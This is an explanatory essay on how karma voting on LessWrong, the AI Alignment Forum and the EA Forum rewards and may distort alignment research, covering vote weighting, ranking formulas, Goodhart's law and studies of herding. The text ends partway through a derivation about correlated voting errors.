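# How online forums can reward valuable alignment research without distorting it

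## What a research forum rewards and how a reward can distort it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including systems too capable for people to check step by step. The field is young, and much of its work appears first on public web forums, where readers do part of the job of a journal's referees and editors by voting.

Three forums host most of this work. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and, increasingly, AI. The AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018 and is a smaller, vetted site for alignment researchers that shares LessWrong's software and database. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. AI safety is one of several causes people discuss there. On all three, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the software adds the votes into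 a score called karma, giving more weight to voters who already have a lot of karma.

### Who posts, who reads, and what an author can gain

Anyone may submit a post to LessWrong, subject to moderation. In a December 2025 fundraising post, Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, counted 748 posts in November 2025. That was a busy month, with about 212 of the posts coming from writers at a residency that required one a day. Lightcone also claimed that ideas from LessWrong had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. It had an incentive to believe this, since it was asking for donations. But Eli Rose, a grantmaker who said he had no special attachment to the site, also described LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of safety research agendas.

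The Alignment Forum is much harder to enter. Its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!* put membership at about 50 to 100 people, who can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Outsiders can submit work and wait up to three days for a decision. The administrators considered the site a better fit for a young field than journals or conferences, and listed "distributed rating of quality", which they equated with peer review, among its advantages. They advised anyone who wanted to join to write a lot of good alignment posts on LessWrong and have members promote them. When a user complained about the membership process in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, the administrators replied that they accept almost no applications and prefer to invite people themselves.

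The EA Forum belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its departing head wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that the team was devoting the equivalent of a bit over 1.5 full-time staff to it that year, and that its value depended on a steady supply of good writing, mostly from a small group of strong contributors.

A well-received post brings its author readers, since karma helps decide what people see. It also brings standing, which on the Alignment Forum can lead to membership. The evidence that it helps authors get jobs is weaker. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed people whose work on global catastrophic risks it considered promising, about 200 in 2020 and 350 in 2023, and asked what had influenced their careers and their work. In the 2023 results that Lightcone published, respondents listed LessWrong among their top influences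 about 40 times, excluding the essays of its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, compared with about 125 times for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Rose, who worked on this programme, warned that the method would detect little harm because it sampled people who had benefited. The surveys also measured the effects of reading and taking part in general, not the effect of a high score on an author.

The link between the forum and grants is mainly personal. Lightcone's head reads LessWrong for about two hours a day and also helps manage the Long Term Future Fund, which funds this kind of work. So at least some grantmakers see what does well on the forum, though this doesn't show how much it influences their decisions.

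### Why alignment work is hard to judge

In much of machine learning, researchers can tell fairly quickly whether an idea worked. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) gives the example of network architecture design, where researchers try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for a given amount of training. Perplexity is imperfect, but everyone in the area agrees that lowering it probably counts as progress. Alignment researchers mostly have no such measure.

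*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) traces this lack to what alignment researchers study. They want to know whether a powerful system will do serious harm once people rely on it, but nobody can safely find out by trying. Researchers therefore measure proxies for that risk. They test models for honesty, train a model to have a known flaw and see whether their tools find it, or read signals from inside the network. Somebody then has to judge what the result implies for a stronger system, with no known correct answer to check that judgment against.

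Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call a task fuzzy when it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't explain how. On other fuzzy tasks people make systematic errors, and the researchers think alignment has many such tasks. This is a particular problem for voting, because adding up many votes cancels the errors that differ from voter to voter but not the errors that most voters share.

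The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguished research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods from conceptual research, where neither helps much. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used public benchmarks and automated auditing tools to score attempted fixes for ten alignment failures. The researchers warned that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that the benchmarks are only proxies for how a model misbehaves in use. Forum readers can therefore check some posts against a score, but karma is often the most visible judgment of the rest.

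Scientists usually correct bad judgements over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on this process, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds the mistake. Even without a disaster, it may take years to learn whether an idea about aligning future systems is useful, but readers start voting within minutes of publication.

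Qualified judges are also scarce. Marks complained that a small group of thought leaders effectively decides what the field considers important, and that a typical project gets "one bit of supervision", which is whether people receive the paper well after it comes out.

### When recognition stands in for quality

Even when authors can't tell whether their work is good, they can nearly always tell whether readers liked it. Their aim can then shift, perhaps without their noticing, from doing good alignment research to doing research that people recognise as good.

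A forum's standards can also reinforce themselves. High-standing researchers decide what counts as good work. Newcomers gain standing by doing work that fits those standards, and perhaps by holding views that fit, and eventually they judge the next newcomers. The Alignment Forum's admission process works this way, since existing members promote the posts that earn an author an invitation. This may be a sensible way to keep quality high, but if the first members had a blind spot, the process has no obvious way to correct it.

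In the *Can we safely automate alignment research?* discussion on LessWrong, a commenter described how other sciences avoid entrenching bad ideas. Some people recognize from early hints that an idea such as plate tectonics is right, then collect increasingly direct evidence until the doubters have to accept it. Where no such evidence is available, the commenter argued, bad ideas survive, nobody can show that the people who proposed them are bad at the job, and those people rise and hire others like themselves. The commenter gave a structural reason to expect entrenchment in alignment research but did not measure how much has occurred.

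Others think this fear overstates how much karma matters. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, replied to Marks that the best scientists have never relied mainly on reception to guide them. He argued that great researchers can judge the quality of their own work, and that anyone who can't should probably work on that skill before any other. One LessWrong author took a similar view. The author had spent about a month of full-time work on two posts that earned 71 and 36 karma, and a few hours each on three posts that earned 57, 60 and 121. The author continued the month-long projects anyway, because they advanced a research agenda and karma was only points on the internet.

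Those figures show one researcher ignoring the score, but they also show that the score would reward a less settled researcher for giving up month-long projects. Another commenter pointed out that karma affects how many people read a post, which an author may care about even without caring about the points. Ngo's description fits people who already have good judgement and a secure position, and a junior researcher looking for a first job has neither. Ngo also argued that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray, and Marks agreed with him on that. If karma is a bad metric of research value, that argument is a reason to worry about it.

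### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The general form of this problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. On a forum, karma may track quality tolerably well while little depends on it, and track it less well once the site uses karma to choose what to show or authors use it to choose what to write.

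Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines more formally. In the paper's notation, a regulator wants a high value of a goal G, can see only a metric M, and keeps whatever has M at or above a threshold c. On a forum, G is the research value of a post, M is its karma, and c is roughly the score it needs to stay in view.

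Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a post's score is M = G + X, where G is its value and X is a normally distributed random error. Selecting posts with a high M favors both high G and high X, so the value of the selected posts will predictably fall short of their scores. The month's top post is probably both good and lucky in its timing.

Extremal Goodhart appears when the relationship between metric and goal is different at extreme values. In one of the simple models, G = M + x up to some point a, and G = M + y beyond it. Among ordinary posts a higher score may well mean that readers learned more, whereas a score five times the usual may mean that a quarrel drew in a crowd who voted for their side. The departing head of the EA Forum noticed something close to this in *Moving on from the EA Forum*: drama drove the most engagement and led to the worst comment sections. (Engagement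 is not karma, but a site can be tempted to steer by either.)

In causal Goodhart, the regulator breaks the link between the metric and the goal by intervening in a way that changes the metric without affecting the goal. If moderators pin a post to the top of the front page to raise its karma, because good posts tend to have high karma, the post will gain karma without getting any better.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people act on the metric to serve their own goals. For example, an author who wants a job learns which topics and tones voters like and writes to suit them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of the problem. In the first, people exploit a selection rule the regulator already uses. In the second, called a "cobra effect", the regulator offers an incentive and people meet its literal terms but not its purpose. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about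 colonial India, where a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. A cash prize for the highest-scoring post would invite a cobra effect.

In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a LessWrong user objected that the regressional kind in Garrabrant's taxonomy isn't Goodhart's law at all. Garrabrant had illustrated it with basketball, where height goes with ability but the tallest person is not the best player. The critic answered that seven-foot players are still better on average than shorter ones, and that height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. On this view, "Goodhart" should cover only failures beyond the error that any imperfect measurement brings. The critic did allow that people underestimate how far two closely correlated quantities can diverge at the top of the range, and that the term might be useful for pointing this out.

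The same user found the "adversarial" category too broad, because it is defined by who is acting, while the regressional and extremal kinds are defined statistically, and because it groups together situations that look rather different, such as badly designed incentives and falsified information. David Manheim conceded in reply that this category had always been less clear than the others. He had come to think that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, an author who games a forum's karma may be adding noise to the score or pushing it into a range where it no longer means much.

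The critic seems right about the original law, which concerned a regularity that collapses when people try to use it for control. The distinction also matters in practice, whatever the two problems are called. If noise is the only problem, the highest-scoring post is still the best bet, and a forum can make scores more accurate with more votes or better-informed voters. But if authors are responding to the score, counting the same votes more carefully won't stop them, and may even give them more reason to chase votes.

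Both problems can enter the same loop. An author posts a piece of work, and readers vote on it, some carelessly and some as a favour to a friend. The software turns the votes into a score, which helps determine who sees the post. As the author gains readers, they also gain standing and occasionally a job or a grant. The author then chooses what to work on next, knowing what the last piece earned.

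## How votes become karma, visibility and influence

On LessWrong, clicking a vote button casts an ordinary upvote or downvote, and holding it casts a strong one. LessWrong's FAQ page tells people to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. The software uses the voter's karma to calculate how many points to add to the post's score or subtract from it. The same points count towards the author's karma, which is the total across all their posts and comments.

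### What one vote is worth

An ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. Strong votes follow a longer scale:

| Voter's karma (at least) | Strong vote | Voter's karma (at least) | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
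| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

These numbers come from the site's page on vote strength, which jimrandomh and other users last edited in April 2024. A November 2025 copy of the LessWrong page has the same values, and so does the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page. (Some older explanations put ordinary votes as high as 3 points, but LessWrong capped them at 2 in February 2020.)

The developers wanted vote strength to grow roughly logarithmically with karma, so that each extra point would take about twice as much karma, but they admitted that they picked numbers that felt right. Between 50,000 and 100,000 karma, a strong vote gains two points instead of one, and a developer who worked on the scale couldn't remember why.

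A strong upvote from someone with 10,000 karma adds 9 points, as much as nine ordinary upvotes from accounts below 1,000 karma. If seven of those accounts have given a comment ordinary upvotes, one strong downvote from the 10,000-karma user takes its score from 7 to −2, not counting the author's own vote.

A user's influence also depends on how often they use strong votes. A user with 100 karma who strong-votes on everything adds 3 points each time, while a user with 10,000 karma who sticks to ordinary votes adds 2. In the comments on LessWrong's page, one person who checked six weeks of their own voting reported strong-voting on at most 1 or 2% of comments and between 5 and 25% of posts. Other users with heavily weighted votes describe similar restraint, but the software doesn't require it.

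### From karma to the front page

LessWrong ranks recent posts with a formula it took from Hacker News, a technology news site:

score = karma / (age + b)^a

Here *b* keeps a brand-new post from getting an enormous score, and *a* controls how fast posts sink. Hacker News calls *a* "gravity". *Hacker's news ranking algorithm* (amix, 2013) gives *b* as 2 hours and *a* as 1.8 for Hacker News. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives a more complicated version that penalizes some stories and raises the vote count to the power 0.8, so each additional vote adds a little less.

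LessWrong can choose its own a and b. With b at 2 hours, an older post needs the following karma to tie with a two-hour-old post that has 10 karma:

| Age of the older post | Karma needed if a = 1.8 | Karma needed if a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 35 | 23 |
| 14 hours | 121 | 53 |
| 30 hours | 422 | 121 |

With Hacker News's exponent, a post more than a day old needs about 42 times the karma of the new post, and with the smaller exponent it needs about 12 times as much. Either way, a post has only a short time to collect the votes that keep it in view.

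Early votes matter for this reason, although the formula gives them no extra weight. With a at 1.8, one point adds about 0.08 to a post's ranking score at hour 2 and about 0.002 at hour 30, no matter when the vote came in. But a point that arrives by hour 2 helps the post while it can still climb, and a higher place brings more readers, some of whom will vote. Suppose one reader in twenty upvotes each of two equally good posts, and each vote is worth 1 point. If 400 people see the first post on the first evening and 100 see the second, the first gains 20 points and the second gains 5, and the software then shows the first to still more people.

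Readers may widen the gap by treating the score as evidence of quality. *Sort forum posts by*, an EA Forum post, calls this an information cascade, in which people reasonably update on each other's opinions but the group can still end up believing something false. The author expects that if two equally good posts are published together, one starting with 100 karma and the other with 1, the first will finish far ahead.

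Real posts also start with unequal scores, though the gap is not that large. By default, LessWrong adds the author's own strong upvote to each new post, so a newcomer's post starts at 1 point and a 10,000-karma author's at 9. One EA Forum user found that the software had cast a strong upvote on behalf of each author of a joint post, so the post started with 8 or 9 points and ranked well above others published at the same time.

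Moderators also affect visibility. By default, the main list shows only posts they have approved for the front page. A frequent poster complained that a post can lose about half its potential karma if it has to wait for approval, because it ages while most readers can't see it. A developer replied that resetting the post's age at approval would overcorrect, because some readers choose to see unapproved posts, and a delayed post would reach the front page with their votes and an age of zero. Moderators also pick about three posts a week to feature and email to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 in January 2025, according to LessWrong.

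LessWrong's default settings also boost posts tagged as being about rationality or understanding the world in general. The team introduced this boost when AI posts seemed likely to take over the site. A post on AI without those tags therefore needs more karma than a boosted post to hold the same place.

The LessWrong team announced in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* that the default list for people with accounts now takes only half its posts from the old formula, based on karma and age. The other half comes from a recommendation engine that uses what each person has clicked, read and voted on. The team wanted to stop burying good older work. In early tests the engine raised the click rate by 20 to 30% over a control group, but by showing people the most clickbait-like posts. The team then made it rotate its suggestions and draw half of them from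 posts more than a year old, even though this meant fewer clicks.

Votes didn't help the team fix this, because they were rare and people voted on the clickbait at least as often as on newer posts. The team has since built a feed that mixes posts with comments, and in *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* it proposed asking people afterwards whether they regretted the time they spent there. That might be a better signal than clicks or votes, if enough people answer.

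### How karma buys more karma

A well-received post also gives its author's future votes more weight. If ten users with 10,000 karma strong-upvote a newcomer's post, the newcomer gains 90 karma. With ten more points, the newcomer reaches 100 karma, and their strong vote is worth 3 points instead of 1. Each strong upvote they cast then gives another author 3 karma, which counts toward that author's own voting power.

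The scale slows this loop considerably. Going from 1,000 karma to 10,000 raises a strong vote from 6 points to 9, and reaching 100,000 raises it only to 13. So a single prolific author can't gain unlimited weight per vote. But a shared taste can still become entrenched, much as it can through the Alignment Forum's invitations, because people who write what high-karma voters like become high-karma voters themselves.

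### The dispute over weighted votes

Defenders of weighted voting worry most about sudden waves of newcomers. When a post on Reddit gets popular, people from outside its topic community vote on it, so the community's highest-scoring posts often have little to do with its topic. LessWrong's developers wanted to keep newcomers from overwhelming the site's culture. One of them said weighted voting felt like the most helpful thing he had worked on there, though he also called it messy.

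Deliberate abuse was another worry. A commenter on *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*, a post about the software that LessWrong and the EA Forum share, recalled that a spammer on the older Reddit-based site created hundreds of accounts to upvote himself and downvote people he disliked. Weighting gives established users more power to counter such votes, but a hundred new accounts still add a hundred points.

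Some EA Forum users add that weighted votes make moderation sustainable, because experienced users push bad posts out of sight before a moderator has to act. One defender agreed with most of the cases where a post's score had fallen below zero. A critic answered that volunteers moderate Reddit's forum for Excel users even though it is about three times as active. Others replied that a forum about effective altruism has to cope with crises that an Excel forum rarely faces, such as the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the movement.

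Critics think the same mechanism protects the views of the earliest users. In *Poll*, Howard (2025) compared his own votes, worth 2 points or 6 if strong, with those of a user with 10 to 100 karma, worth 1 or 2. He argued that people with popular views earn karma and so gain voting power, which they can use to vote down dissent, hiding it and discouraging people from posting more. Another critic pointed out that the most active users are probably already the most committed to the movement's beliefs, so weighting strengthens an existing bias. One supporter replied that high karma goes with good taste in posts and that strong downvotes rarely bury good material, though he could imagine the users with the most voting power someday defending an old orthodoxy against newer users.

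Critics also doubt that karma gives extra voting power to the right people. Karma accumulates with time spent on the forum, so a successful academic who rarely posts has less influence than a hobbyist who comments every day. One user whose votes carry heavy weight said that vote weighting selects for people whose time has low market value.

Strong votes can also let a minority override a majority. Suppose six users with 1,000 karma each give a comment an ordinary upvote, for 12 points, and two users with 10,000 karma strong-downvote it, for −18. The comment stands at −6 although three-quarters of the voters upvoted it, and the site may collapse it so that later readers don't see it. The six could have used strong votes too, but they couldn't have known they needed to. An EA Forum commenter compared hiding a comment this way to ending debate in a parliament, which usually requires more than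 a bare majority.

Because users give up nothing by casting a strong vote, anyone who suspects opponents of casting them has a reason to do the same. Some of the restraint users report could disappear in a heated argument, when it's most useful. The person who reviewed six weeks of voting said they often use strong votes during community controversies.

Heavy votes are also easier to trace. If a score drops by 13 points during an argument between two people, and only one of them has a vote that large, the other can guess who cast it. One high-karma user told the developers that this made extra voting power feel like a disadvantage, and suggested a cap of around 5 points. A developer had found it hard to identify voters in practice, but the team considered attaching names to strong votes or making all votes public. It was reluctant to make people justify their votes, because it wanted each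 vote to be an independent judgement.

Much of this dispute is about how steep the scale should be. When the EA Forum proposed weighted votes, a critic asked what a maximum of 16 times a new user's weight would achieve that 2 or 4 times would not. The argument about newcomers only supports a gap between new and established accounts, not giving someone with 100,000 karma about twice the strong vote of someone with 1,000. LessWrong's developers defended that difference separately, saying that people who had contributed most to the site's ideas should have more influence than people who had merely been around for a while. Whether this improves the ranking is an empirical question, but both sides have mostly argued from their own impressions of the forums.

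### Karma inflation

Newer posts also tend to have higher scores. Before the EA Forum's overhaul in late 2018, every vote counted for one point. The new software made some votes worth more but didn't recalculate the old ones, so a post that 30 people upvoted in 2017 shows 30 karma, while a similar post from a few years later may show 60 or more. Readership also grew. At one point, 32 of the EA Forum's 50 highest-scoring posts were less than a year old.

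Better writing could explain part of that, but probably not much. Because of inflation, the Forum's staff switched from subtracting a fixed amount of karma to subtracting a percentage when they down-weight posts about the community itself. The thresholds for heavier votes don't adjust similarly, so as karma becomes easier to earn, more users reach them and scores rise further.

One remedy is to divide a post's karma by the average for the month in which it appeared. A post with 60 karma in a month that averaged 20 scores 3, and a post with 90 in a later month that averaged 45 scores 2, so the older post ranks higher. When an EA Forum user tried this, recent posts still dominated the top of the list. Commenters suggested comparing each post with the best of its month, or scaling karma by the total voting power of all users.

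### Splitting one score into several

When a comment argues carefully for a conclusion that most readers reject, some will upvote it for the argument and others will downvote it for the conclusion. The total won't show which group was larger. To separate these judgments, LessWrong added a second vote on comments, for agreement and disagreement, which it still called an experiment in July 2022. A comment can now have high karma and negative agreement, so the author can see that readers valued the contribution but think it's wrong.

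The Alignment Forum has its own karma score, which helps readers tell who is voting. The software copies every Alignment Forum post to LessWrong and shows both scores there, marking the Alignment Forum's with an omega. A vote on the LessWrong copy changes the LessWrong score, and also changes the Alignment Forum score if the voter has Alignment Forum voting rights. A much higher LessWrong score might mean that a post appeals more to general readers than to alignment researchers, but the Alignment Forum has far fewer voters, so its scores would tend to be lower even if everyone agreed.

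Neither change settles whether karma measures how good a post is or how many people saw it. A LessWrong developer noted that even if all readers voted according to quality, adding up their votes would still favour the posts with the most readers. Adding votes up also hides disagreement, because a post with 30 points for and 30 against has the same total as one nobody voted on.

In November 2021 the LessWrong user Raelifin proposed in *Improving on the Karma System* that a post's score be the average of its ratings instead of the sum of its votes. Readers would rate a post from half a star to five stars, with up to one star each for qualities such as clarity, correctness and friendliness. A separate button would let them thank the author, so that liking someone wouldn't count as a judgement of the work.

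The plan also breaks the link between writing popular posts and having a heavier vote. Each user would have a judging reputation, starting at zero, which writing could not raise. Moderators would carefully rate a sample of posts, and reputation would move from users whose ratings had differed from the moderators' to users whose ratings had been close. A post's rating would be the average of its readers' ratings, weighted by reputation, together with two artificial ratings of 1.75 and 3.75 that carry a weight of 1 each and keep the first real rating from dominating. If a reader with a reputation of 10 gives 4.5 stars and a reader with a reputation of 2 gives 2 stars, the result is

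(10 × 4.5 + 2 × 2 + 1.75 + 3.75) / (10 + 2 + 1 + 1) ≈ 3.9

which the site would display as 4 stars. A hundred new accounts would have no effect on it, since their reputations are all zero.

Raelifin admitted that the scheme handled controversy and bandwagons no better than karma does, and that a low star rating might hurt more than a low score. Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate, because someone who thinks a post deserves 3 stars and sees it at 4 can pull it down further by giving it half a star than by giving it 3. If the moderators misjudged a kind of research, users would gain reputation by learning to misjudge it in the same way.

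## How well karma tracks value, and what selecting on it loses

Testing whether karma tracks value requires another measure of value. Most people who have tried this used readers' later opinions, because by then readers had some idea which posts they were still using.

### Karma against later judgement

The best-known comparison uses the EA Forum's Decade Review, in which any user could score past posts from −9 to +9 by how valuable they had been. In *Karma Police*, Nathan Young compared the rankings of the review's top 150 posts with their positions in the forum's list of top posts by inflation-adjusted karma. The correlation was 0.47, which Young considered a passing grade for karma.

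The correlation is less reliable than it looks because Young had collected only the top 371 posts by karma, and over half of the 150 reviewed posts weren't among them. He gave every missing post a karma rank of 1,000, so a post that was really 372nd counts the same as one that was 3,000th. A different placeholder would have produced a different correlation.

Young also started from the posts that won the review, so his comparison can reveal good posts that karma missed, but not popular posts that reviewers later rated poorly. Leaving out posts that did worse in the review also tends to weaken the correlation, so it could be higher across all posts.

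The review is also only a proxy for value. Many of the same people probably voted on karma and in the review, and any blind spot they share would make the two rankings agree more than they should. Young noted that reviewers had too many posts to read, and that posts of huge value to a small group probably still ranked too low. The second problem seems especially serious for alignment research, where only thirty readers may be able to use a very valuable post.

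Another EA Forum user compared karma with a researcher's estimates of how much good some prize-winning posts had done, measured in "quality-adjusted research papers". The correlation was about 0.4, but with only eight posts, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to close to 0.9. The user also tried the logarithm, the square root and the square of karma, and all fitted about equally well, so we can't tell from these data whether a post with twice the karma is worth twice as much.

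On LessWrong, a commenter found a correlation of 0.355 between karma and votes in one Annual Review. Excluding a post that people had voted down because of its author raises the correlation to 0.425. These figures are fairly close together, which is mildly reassuring, but they mostly compare a community's opinion with its own later opinion.

More recent attempts have had trouble finding a measure independent of karma. The EA Forum asked users which posts from 2022 they had found most valuable, but it listed the posts by karma. *Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable or underrated* acknowledged that this may have made high-karma posts look better than they were. One user asked a chatbot to grade posts for epistemic quality, but a commenter suspected that it was grading tone and complexity, which may also attract votes.

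There appears to be no published figure of this kind for technical alignment posts. A commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts* thought typical LessWrong and Alignment Forum commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper, which is one reason to expect a weaker correlation. The Alignment Forum's separate score might track value better because its voters are vetted, but that is also untested.

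### Posts that everyone can vote on

Karma adds up votes, so a post's score depends partly on how many people feel able to vote on it. Suppose 1,000 people see two posts. Only 100 of them can follow the first, a technical post, and 40 of those upvote it. The second is about the site's new font, which 900 people have an opinion on, and 90 of those upvote it. The font post gets more than twice the karma, even though only 10% of the people who could judge it upvoted it, compared with 40% for the technical post.

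The EA Forum's staff described this problem in January 2023. Posts about effective altruism as a community had taken all ten top places by karma in 2022, though they received less than a third of all karma. The staff thought this misled newcomers about what the community cared about. They also worried that authors would gradually come to care more about community topics without deciding to chase votes.

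One user disagreed that this was a fault in karma, arguing that a high score is useful because ordinary readers can take it as a sign that they will probably understand and enjoy a post. On this view, karma has many false negatives, because it misses good niche posts, but few false positives. Another user objected that the staff were assuming community posts mattered less, even though 80,000 Hours at the time listed building effective altruism among its most pressing problems.

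The first objection is somewhat persuasive if karma only guides readers. It is much less so if karma also raises authors' standing, because a researcher whose work is useful to thirty specialists then loses out to one whose work is mildly interesting to a thousand people. The second objection doesn't really answer the staff's argument that easy topics would get more votes than hard ones even among topics the community considered important. A discussion of fonts, for example, would still get more votes than one about how to improve fact-checking.

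Voters can offset this a little. One user said they mostly read community posts, because those took less energy, but saved nearly all their upvotes for technical ones.

The Forum's staff had already tried several remedies. They let readers filter posts by topic, but most people didn't change the settings. In June 2022 they gave community posts less weight on the front page for new and logged-out users, and later decided that leaving out existing users had been a mistake. They also opened subforums for a few subjects, but hardly anyone used them, according to Lizka, Phadke and Clifford (2023), in *“Community” posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more*. The site had a little under 10,000 monthly users, of whom perhaps 1,000 to 3,000 posted or commented, so there may have been too few people to split among subforums.

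In February 2023 the staff moved community posts into their own section, lower on the front page. Only moderators and other appointed helpers could apply the tag that sent a post there, because Lizka and colleagues feared that authors would try to avoid it. Young had already seen authors avoiding the tag when it only lowered a post's ranking.

After about a month, the staff decided to keep the section. Of the 45 people who answered a survey, nearly three-quarters rated it 5 or higher on a 7-point scale. In *Design changes and the community section*, the staff reported that community posts were still consistently among the most viewed and that difficult conversations had continued. They called the section a "bandaid". They had not randomly assigned users to the old or new page, and as a commenter pointed out, comparing engagement before and after a change can't show what the change caused.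 Scandals in the community had driven much of the earlier traffic, and these were dying down anyway.

A staff member later compared the karma of posts she had chosen for the Forum's newsletter, leaving out the best few. She thought the rest were of roughly similar quality, but Community posts averaged about 100 karma and the others about 80. This was a small check based on one person's informal judgement, but it suggests that moving Community posts had not removed their advantage in votes.

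The boundary between community posts and other posts has also caused trouble. In the discussion of *The 'community' tag is problematic*, a former member of the team said she still regularly saw posts she thought were misclassified. She had also worried from the start that the section would suppress useful criticism. Criticism of a movement's institutions is almost always about the community, so any rule that hides community posts will hide a lot of that criticism.

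The Forum's newest remedy relies more on editors. In *The Featured Page*, Tremlett (2026) announced an experimental home page for posts that could change how people use their money or careers to do good. Moderators choose most of the posts, but the page also includes nearly all others above 100 karma, to guard against moderators' blind spots. Community posts can't qualify through karma, but moderators can add them. Tremlett expected about six posts a week from moderators and two from votes. One commenter noted that posts might be less likely to reach 100 karma if the default page didn't show them, which would weaken the safeguard against moderators' mistakes.

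These changes leave the karma a post earns from each vote the same. One user suggested varying it by topic, so that a 6-point strong vote might count as 4 points on a community post or 9 on a post about a neglected topic. Another proposed dividing karma by the number of views, which would help a good post with a dull title. Both ideas would reduce the reward for broad appeal, but the first would make arguments about tags more bitter, since an author's karma would depend on the tags.

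Karma may be similarly biased among alignment posts. In *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, Kniejski (2025) studied posts that appeared on both the EA Forum and LessWrong. For a given amount of EA Forum karma, AI safety posts earned more on LessWrong than posts about other causes. Among AI safety posts, those about risks, predictions and hypothetical scenarios gained the most LessWrong karma for each extra point on the EA Forum. People can follow these posts without technical training. But Kniejski used EA Forum karma as a proxy for quality, so the model can't show whether either site rewarded the right posts, and a few outliers strongly affected the results.

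### When voters follow one another

Voters may also copy each other's mistakes. A high score could persuade people that a post is good, but good posts also attract high scores, so watching a forum won't separate the two effects. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) separated them with an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with a raised rating, a lowered rating or no change, so any later difference between the groups had to come from the changed ratings.

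The next person to see a comment with a raised rating was 32% more likely to upvote it, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. These comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

In the experiment, lowered ratings attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment deserved better, and the two roughly cancelled out. An EA Forum moderator described voting this way, by asking whether a comment was underrated or overrated at its current score. Such corrective voting helps against unfair downvotes, but the experiment suggests that people do it much less when a score is too high.

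A visible score could change the voting result by changing people's opinions or by changing who votes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reported that the altered ratings brought in more votes, but the researchers found little sign that they brought in a different kind of voter. Within groups of similar users, the share of upvotes changed. Taylor concluded that changed opinions were at least a significant part of the effect.

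It's unclear how far these numbers apply to a research forum. The participants rated short comments on news stories, and people who have spent an hour on a technical post may rely less on its score. Raised ratings also climbed further only in some subjects, including politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics or IT. Duncan Watts, who had also researched social influence, told MIT News that the difference between raised and lowered ratings might partly reflect a general tendency to vote positively on that site.

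Even so, if readers herd on LessWrong as they did on the news site, established authors get some of their karma because their posts start with a heavier automatic upvote.

Gwern, a writer and longtime LessWrong user, ran a test on the site in 2012, after another user noticed that many top posts had a first comment beginning with "Upvoted". In Gwern's *LW anchoring experiment*, participants who had just published a post flipped a coin to decide whether to comment "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" from a second account, with a generic reason such as "very interesting" or "not enough math". They cast no actual vote, and Gwern recorded the post's karma a month later.

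The eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with a negative one averaged about 21. One post with 120 karma accounted for much of the gap, and without it the positive group averaged 33. Under a test that assumes no particular distribution, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine if the comments had no effect (p = 0.11), or one in five without that post (p = 0.20).

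The result is compatible with a large effect or with none. Gwern also fitted a model that gave a tiny p-value, but it assumed that karma varies no more than a count of independent events would, and the variance in the negative group was more than six times that. Gwern had meant to continue for a year but lost interest and stopped early. The experiment had no group without a comment, so even a real difference wouldn't show whether praise had helped or criticism had hurt. Readers voted the negative comments down to about −6 on average, and may have hidden some of them.

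Haldar's *The difference between a herd and a crowd* describes music experiments that better test how herding affects the link between quality and success. The researchers measured quality by the songs listeners chose when they couldn't see other people's choices. When listeners could see those choices, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other outcome was possible. If posts behave similarly, karma can probably separate very good posts from very bad ones, but is much less useful for ranking those in between.

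### Why more votes don't cancel shared errors

Voters can make the same mistakes because they share tastes or because they saw the same score. Even a weak correlation between their errors sharply limits how much a forum gains from more votes.

Let each of *n* votes contain an error with variance σ², and let any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

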